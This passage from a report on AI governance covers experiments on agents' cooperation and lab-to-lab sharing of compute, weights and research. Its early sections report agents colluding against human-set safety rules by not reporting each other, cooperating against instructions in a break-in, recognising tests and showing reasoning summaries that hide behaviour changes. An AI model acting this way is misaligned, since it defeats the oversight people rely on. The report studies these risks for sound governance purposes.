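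Fable often accepted its own shutdown to keep another agent running, and making its choices public hardly changed this. Perrault and Wilder conclude that expected returns explain little of its behaviour. The main exception was the agent that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. When its choices were public, Fable refused to answer 43 of 48 requests about giving up its own existence for a copy, so that result is weak evidence.

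Perrault and Wilder described a copy of Sol as either its "continuation" or a "fork", with otherwise identical explanations. Sol often accepted its own shutdown in return for 10,000 credits for its continuation, but almost never did so for a fork. The expected return was the same in both cases, so the researchers attribute the difference to concern that depends on how close the other agent seems. Whoever writes an agent's instructions could therefore switch this kind of cooperation on or off by changing one word.

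None of these agents had made an agreement, and the other agent never replied. The experiment measures willingness to help, which an owner doesn't always want. A company could hardly use a purchasing agent that valued the seller's money as highly as the company's own. To keep agreements reliably, an agent needs to give the other side what it was promised, while still bargaining for its owner over everything else.

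### Differences between laboratories

Since these three models behaved so differently, an agent's partner would like to know which laboratory trained it. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, compared four Chinese laboratories. Their models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and one separate model turned them all into code, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. In simulated populations of 12, the more successful strategies then spread until only one type was left. The table shows how often that type was the aggressive one:

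| Model | Equal start, no errors | Equal start, 10% of moves reversed | Aggressive majority at the start, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% |

In the first column, Qwen and Kimi differ significantly from GLM and DeepSeek. The four models average 5 per cent, the same as four Western models in earlier work, so a model's laboratory predicts its result better than its country of origin does. The comparison with the Western models is rough because in the earlier work each company's own model had written the code.

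The instructions told each model which attitude to adopt, so a low figure doesn't mean that a model is peaceful. Qwen's aggressive strategies never cooperated. They earned about 1 per round, while the cooperative ones earned 3 with each other, so the aggressive strategies died out. When there were errors, the cooperative strategies lost much of this advantage, and Qwen went from the lowest figure to the highest.

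The ranking also depends on the prompt. When Zúñiga Bolívar presented the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, aggressive strategies won in 13 per cent of runs for DeepSeek, 14 for Qwen, 18 for Kimi and 21 for GLM. DeepSeek now had the lowest figure, and Kimi's had risen by 16 points, twice the gap between the highest and lowest laboratories in the first column. The laboratory matters, but it would be unwise to choose a trading partner by such a ranking.

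### When agents keep faith with each other and not with people

An agent that keeps its agreements with other agents may still break the safety rules that people set for it. Suppose two developers have their agents check each other's compliance with a compute limit. Each agent gains by reporting the other, but both do better if neither reports. In this prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperate by keeping quiet, and the developers' commitment fails as a result. Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion, and they expect it to become easier as agents learn more about one another. Contracts and mediators could also help agents collude if nobody else checks the terms.

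The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can cooperate against their instructions. Perrault and Wilder note that the public evidence doesn't establish why. If agents value their group's success for its own sake, they may keep helping one another even when their rewards are opposed. If they help copies of themselves only because the copies share their goals, giving them conflicting goals should end the cooperation.

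Developers might try to prevent collusion by using different models to check each other. That could work with an agent like Sol, which favours other agents it sees as close to itself. It would be less reliable with one like Fable, which was generous to almost everyone. People would still need to check some of the reports themselves.

### What games can predict about deployment

Perrault and Wilder warn that their results may not hold in other settings, because current models readily change their behaviour with the wording and the role they are given. They expect future models to have more stable dispositions, since developers have commercial reasons to train agents that behave consistently over long periods.

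Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. When choices were private, GLM mentioned that it might be in a test in 19 per cent of its responses and Fable in 4 per cent. Sol mentioned it in only 4 of 400 responses across all settings. But even when told explicitly that it was being evaluated, GLM mentioned this less than half the time, so the lack of a mention is poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test. An owner also can't rely on an agent's stated reasons, because several changes in Sol's behaviour barely showed in the summaries of its reasoning.

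Games are therefore a poor guide to how often a particular agent will break its agreements at work, but a better guide to which safeguards an owner needs. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, most models defected without safeguards, and enforced contracts helped a mixed group of models more than reputation did. The experiments give owners good reason not to rely on an unenforced promise from another company's agent.

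Developers that use agents to carry out a shared safety commitment could now make each company liable for whatever its agents do, including copies it has since deleted or altered. They could also have a third party keep records that neither company's agents can change. The agents would still need to be competent at following the terms, but the commitment would not depend on their goodwill towards each other.

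## Should developers share compute or model weights with rivals?

A developer can give a rival more to lose from breaking a safety commitment by sharing research, computing power or the use of a model, and stopping if the rival cheats. But the rival may keep what it has already received and use it to race. Whether sharing protects the commitment or undermines it depends largely on what the developer can take back.

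### What the giver can take back

Developers can share four different things with rivals. They can share safety findings, which are methods for making models safer and reports of what has gone wrong. They can let rivals send requests to a running model while keeping the weights on their own computers. They can also lend or rent out compute, or hand over a copy of their weights.

| What a developer shares | Can it withdraw it? | What the recipient gains in capability | What the giver learns |
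|---|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | No | Usually little, though some safety methods also improve models | Little, unless the recipient reports its results |
| Access to a running model | Yes, but the recipient keeps the answers | Help with its work, and answers it can train on | What the recipient asks, and how often |
| Compute | Yes, but the recipient keeps what it trained | Faster or larger training, or more customers | How much the recipient uses, and roughly what for |
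| Model weights | No | Nearly everything the finished model can do, and the freedom to alter it | Nothing about later use |

A developer keeps its commitment if its δ is at least 2/(5 − *w*), where *w* is what it earns per round after cooperation ends. If a copy of a rival's weights raises *w* from 1 to 2, the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the developer instead relies on a rival's compute, and losing it after a breach would lower *w* from 1 to 0, the minimum δ falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

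The first calculation assumes that the weights help only a developer that has stopped cooperating. If they were worth an extra 1 per round to an honest recipient too, the 3 and the 5 in the payoff table would also rise by 1, and the minimum δ would stay at 0.5. Sharing weights weakens a commitment because a recipient that keeps its promise of restraint is limited in how it may use them, while one that breaks it can keep training them freely.

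The second calculation assumes that the recipient relies on its rival's compute instead of building its own data centres. The minimum δ would still be 0.4 if the recipient had its own chips and the rival's compute added 1 per round. The recipient would then earn 4 per round while it kept the commitment, 6 in the round it broke it and 1 in each round afterwards. Sharing compute can therefore support a commitment even if the recipient could survive on its own chips.

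### Safety findings are the easiest to share

Rivals have shared safety technology under much worse conditions than today's. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) describes how the United States shared basic nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963. More complex technology was harder to share because scientists had to teach one another skills that are difficult to write down, without giving away secrets. Ding argues that this took trust built through close technical cooperation. AI developers may face the same difficulty. A company can easily describe a filter that blocks questions about weapons, but explaining how it secures a training run may reveal how the run works.

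Safety findings that don't make models more capable barely change *w*, but they may still lead developers to go faster. In Gan's model of a race between three labs, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs didn't speed up. But the labs raise the share of compute they give to capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Losing about a quarter of the gain is a good reason to combine shared safety research with a limit on speed, but the remaining gain still favours sharing the research over keeping it secret.

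### What if every lab published everything?

Gan also considers what would happen if labs published all their capability findings at once. The labs would give up any technical lead, but in Gan's model, publishing slows them to the pace they would choose together, without anyone setting a speed limit.

Publication removes both causes of the race. All labs work from the same findings, so one lab's research brings every lab's arrival forward equally and doesn't improve its own chance of winning the prize. Each lab also bears the full danger of its research, because speeding up adds to the danger from all three labs' models, rather than only from its own third of them as it would with separate research. The benefit of arriving earlier and the added danger then grow in the same proportion.

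Gan notes that real publication would fall short of this. A lab that publishes late has a head start for as long as the delay lasts. By Gan's formula, a lab three months ahead of two equal rivals has a 39 per cent chance of winning the prize instead of 33, so a short delay brings back only part of the contest. Private research is a bigger problem, because a lab that hides its findings can still read everyone else's, and it keeps what it has read even after the others find out and stop publishing. The promise to publish therefore depends on monitoring research, which is the hardest thing to monitor.

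Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. If American labs slowed down because none of them could get ahead, a Chinese lab could use their findings without publishing its own. Sharing findings only with domestic labs would require a way to keep them from leaking abroad.

Gan makes another equally important assumption by measuring the shared research effort as the labs' average. Under this assumption, three labs that pool their findings progress no faster than one lab working alone at the same rate. In practice, pooling would probably spare them duplicate work and speed up progress at any given level of spending, so they would have to cut their research further to slow progress to the same pace.

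### Access to a running model

Developers already cut off rivals' access to their models, though mostly for commercial reasons. According to the newsletter article *Access Revoked*, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding tool, in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI's staff had used Claude for internal comparisons before a major launch. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems.

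The best-documented case concerns Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

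Withdrawing access is only a partial remedy, as one of the breaches it had in mind shows. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Musk had admitted in court that xAI trained its models on the output of OpenAI's, a practice known as distillation. Cutting off xAI's access would not remove whatever its models had already learned from that output.

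The threat was also weak. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest its contract provided for. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. Users could still connect their own OpenAI accounts or go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. On the same day, Anthropic promised more compute for Claude in Cursor. Losing one supplier hardly lowers *w* when others are so ready to step in.

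Withdrawing access would be a stronger penalty for a developer that depended on one model for its research, particularly if all the leading developers withdrew access together. But a joint refusal to supply a competitor carries the antitrust risk described earlier. Developers would also be wise to keep access for safety tests separate from commercial access, so that a business dispute doesn't end the tests they use to check one another.

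### Renting compute from a competitor

Some developers depend on a competitor's compute. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs models on Google's chips, while Google DeepMind competes with it. Such arrangements give the supplier a possible way to enforce a commitment, but only if it can act quickly. Suppose a breach ends cooperation after one round as usual, but the supplier takes longer to cut off the compute:

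| Extra rounds before the cut-off | Minimum δ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| One | 0.45 |
| Two | 0.47 |
| The supplier never cuts it off | 0.50 |

A delay of one round halves the benefit. A notice period like the one in OpenAI's contract with Cursor would therefore remove much of it, so a contract meant to protect a safety commitment would need a separate clause that allows suspension within days.

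The supplier must also be willing to use that clause. It loses rental income when it cuts off a large customer, and it may also own part of that customer. A supplier that competes with the developer has the opposite temptation, since it could gain customers by falsely accusing the developer of a breach. It would be safer to let an independent arbitrator decide whether a breach has occurred.

The recipient keeps the models it has already trained, even if its compute is cut off promptly. If those models are worth 1 per round to a developer that has broken its commitment, they cancel the loss of the compute, and the minimum δ returns to 0.5. The threat of a cut-off is strongest early in a large training run, when the recipient has gained little from the compute.

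A supplier can also take over a company that depends on it, and a commitment between the two would then mean little. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that Cursor and SpaceX announced a partnership in April 2026 that combined Cursor's product with SpaceX's compute. The deal let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee, and in June SpaceX chose to buy.

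### Compute for safety work only

Developers could try to avoid strengthening a rival by sharing compute only for safety work. Felstead lists this as a possible form of collaboration and expects it to help smaller companies test their models and to keep safety work from being neglected for lack of resources.

A rule that shared compute be used only for safety research is hard to enforce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or serving users, but that safety research is harder to tell from capability research. Some safety research also makes models more capable.

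A developer can keep to the terms of a compute loan and still use it to speed up its capability research. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs to different uses. If a rival lends a developer 1,000 chips for safety tests, the developer can use them for tests it had already planned and move 1,000 of its own chips to capability research. The loan adds to safety only if the developer does more safety work than it would have done anyway. A jointly run testing centre would make this easier to check, because the partners could compare each company's own spending on safety before and after the centre opened.

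### Does cheaper compute make a race safer?

Compute provided without conditions can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. If anyone causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a loss.

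Compute spent on performance makes a system more capable, but a more capable system is also harder to make safe. The size of this penalty is *θ*. At *θ* = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster for the same spending on safety. Two other numbers measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, *α* for safety and *β* for performance. If a developer multiplies all its compute by *c* and divides it as before, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

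*c*^(*α* − *θβ*)

If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, doubling a developer's compute raises its chance of avoiding a disaster from 80 to 83 per cent when *θ* is 0.5, but lowers it to 74 per cent when *θ* is 2. More compute lowers safety exactly when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, meaning that performance outpaces safety as compute grows. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition determines whether cheaper compute for everyone lowers safety when identical developers adjust their spending to one another.

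Cheaper compute for just one developer can raise or lower safety, depending on the size of the discount. A moderate discount can lower safety, because the developer spends much of it on performance and its rivals neglect safety to keep up. With a very large discount, the rivals can hardly compete, so the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety and the chance of a disaster approaches zero. This last result assumes that the prize has a fixed value. A developer that also wanted better performance for its own sake would keep spending on performance.

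In the model, if two developers differ only in how much they mind a disaster, it is often safer to give a discount to the less careful one. With a comfortable lead, that developer feels less pressure to cut corners, and its careful rival doesn't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Giving the discount to the more careful developer is safer if only the winner can cause a disaster and the less careful developer thinks safety is trivially easy.

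Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many values but did not prove them. They also consider a government or cloud company that sets prices from outside the race, whereas a developer that gives compute to a rival has less left for itself, so it weakens its own position while strengthening the rival's. Still, the result about moderate discounts is a reason not to share just enough compute to turn a distant follower into a close one, unless the follower promises something in return.

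### Technology in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a bargain between two states. The follower stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, both race from then on.

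Each discovery brings immediate benefits, and one will be transformative, though neither side knows in advance which. The side that reaches it first gains in every later period, and the other loses. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both. Under the bargain, the leader is certain to reach the transformative discovery first, while the follower receives useful technology without paying for research. Accidents are less frequent because only the leader tries out new discoveries, and the follower doesn't have to repeat its mistakes.

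Whether both sides accept depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research succeeds in 40 per cent of periods, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the transformative one:

| Follower's distance behind the leader | Does the follower accept? | Does the leader accept? |
|---|---|---|
| One discovery | No, it has a good chance of winning | Yes |
| Two discoveries | Yes | Yes |
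| Three or more | Yes | No, it expects to win anyway |

The leader and follower will both accept the bargain only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. This applies in cases like this one, where ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that a follower would keep researching however far behind it was. If such discoveries are worth little, a distant follower gives up on its own, so the leader doesn't need to offer anything. If they are worth too much, the two won't agree to the bargain whatever the gap.

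High stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 per period in the same example, the follower would accept at any gap, but the leader no longer would, because it has too little to fear from a race to give anything away.

Instead of sharing technology, a leader could pay its rival to stay out of the race, but *The IAEA Solution* identifies cases where sharing works and payment doesn't. A follower that takes money and does no research falls further behind every year, until it can no longer race effectively and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and would resume racing while it still could, so the leader won't pay in the first place. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the follower close enough to punish a leader that breaks its word. In other cases, only payment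 works.

The bargain raises the follower's *w*, because the follower keeps every discovery it has received. But the prospect of losing future discoveries gives it a reason to keep its commitment. A steady flow of technology can therefore support a commitment where a single large gift would not.

Stafford and Trager also tested whether the bargain survives without monitoring. It can survive even if the leader can't see whether the follower is researching in secret, for instance when the transformative discovery is probably far off or accidents would do great harm. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them one at a time on a fixed schedule. But after a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing new to share, and the follower can't tell this apart from cheating.

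Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other members with civilian nuclear energy and those members give up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries can build such weapons, but only nine have done so. The record also illustrates the risk of raising *w*. Some of the studies Stafford and Trager cite found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme.

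The leading AI developer could perhaps offer a rival all its research older than a certain date if the rival gave up frontier research, much as countries have been offered nuclear energy technology in exchange for not building weapons. But nuclear energy is useful to a country without weapons, whereas a company that gives up frontier research gives up its main business. The rival might accept if it expected to lose the race anyway. The deal would also invite an antitrust case, because one company would be giving the other research in exchange for not competing.

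### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its charter, OpenAI promises to assist a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, and asks for nothing in return. OpenAI would then be a follower helping the leader, whereas in Stafford and Trager's model the leader helps the follower.

OpenAI's promise could end a race at its most dangerous stage, when a close rival has the most reason to cut corners on safety. But OpenAI would have to accept that a competitor was both ahead and careful enough, and a company that wanted to keep competing could always find fault with its rival's safety work.

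OpenAI could stop supplying compute to a leading developer at any time, but if it handed over its weights and research and let its own programme run down, it could no longer restrain a leader that became careless. A developer that wanted to keep the charter's promise of assistance safely could first offer compute and staff for safety work, and hold back its weights until an outside body had some control over how the leader used them.

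### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives them to all its rivals at once. Meta did this with Llama 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did it with DeepSeek-V3. In Gan's model, labs publish their findings as they make them, whereas a developer usually releases weights only after training and can keep its data and next model secret.

Openly releasing a model raises *w* most for developers that are behind. The minimum δ might rise to 0.67 for a follower that could build on the published model, but it stays at 0.5 for a company whose own models are better, because that company gains little from the release. The closer a published model is to the frontier, the greater the number of companies that can leave a commitment and still have a strong model to start from.

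Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't retrieve the copies, even if someone later finds a dangerous ability in the model. Anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards, and a coordinated pause would not affect those copies. But publishing also lets outsiders examine the model without the developer's permission, which makes it easier to check the developer's claims about its safety. Developers could offer much of that benefit without publishing the weights by letting outside researchers examine them on the developers' own computers.

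### Jointly held keys and neutral custody

Rivals could also share control of compute without handing it over. For example, a data centre could run only as long as two of three key holders, its owner, a rival and a neutral inspector, renew its permission every week. If the owner broke the commitment, the other two could let the permission lapse without the long notice period of an ordinary contract. The rival couldn't cut off the compute by itself, because the owner and the inspector could keep the centre running if the rival made a false accusation.

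Established techniques can split a digital key so that any two of three holders can use it together. It is harder to build a data centre whose owner can't bypass the lock or train a model somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten's suggestion that inspectors could cut the power to monitored buildings comes close to a shared lock, but it would give control to inspectors alone. The government of the country where the data centre stands could also override any private arrangement.

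A neutral custodian could hold model weights in a similar way. It would need the only usable copy, because an owner that kept another could still run the model itself. The custodian would run the model for the owner on secure machines and stop if the owner broke the shared commitments. Microsoft and Amazon offer a partial precedent, since they already provide OpenAI's models to their cloud customers. But they do so as OpenAI's business partners and have no duty to its rivals to withhold the models.

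A custodian could instead punish a breach by destroying the developer's weights or giving them to the rivals harmed. Giving them to rivals would be a severe penalty, but more companies would then have a possibly dangerous model. Destroying them would be safer, provided that no other copy existed. In either case, the custodian would become an attractive target for thieves.

None of the five joint arrangements described earlier reportedly includes jointly held keys or neutral custody of weights. Placing a single model's weights in neutral custody would be easier to try than locking a whole data centre, and the first could perhaps be a model that its developer has decided not to release.

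### When sharing helps and when it arms a defector

Before sharing anything, a developer can consider what its rival would have right after the sharing is cut off. If the rival would be better placed to race than if the sharing had never begun, the rival's *w* has risen, and the developer needs some other benefit or penalty to offset the increase.

| What a developer shares | It strengthens a commitment if | It arms a defector if |
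|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | They make the recipient's models safer without making them much more capable | The recipient uses the lower risk as a reason to go faster |
| Capability findings | Everyone publishes at once, or the leader releases older findings steadily in return for restraint | One developer reads the others' findings and hides its own |
| Access to a running model | The recipient depends on it and has no good substitute | The recipient can train a competing model on the answers |
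| Compute | The giver can stop it within days, and the recipient would miss it | The recipient has already trained what it needs, or moves its own chips to capability research |
| Model weights | The recipient can use them only on machines that someone else controls | The recipient gets a copy |

Sharing in one direction restrains only the recipient. If A supplies compute to B, B's minimum δ may fall to 0.4, while A's stays at 0.5 because A loses nothing when the arrangement ends. A might be more tempted to break the commitment, because B would lose the compute if it retaliated. The arrangement protects both sides better if B supplies something in return that A would miss as much, such as access to a model that A uses in its research.
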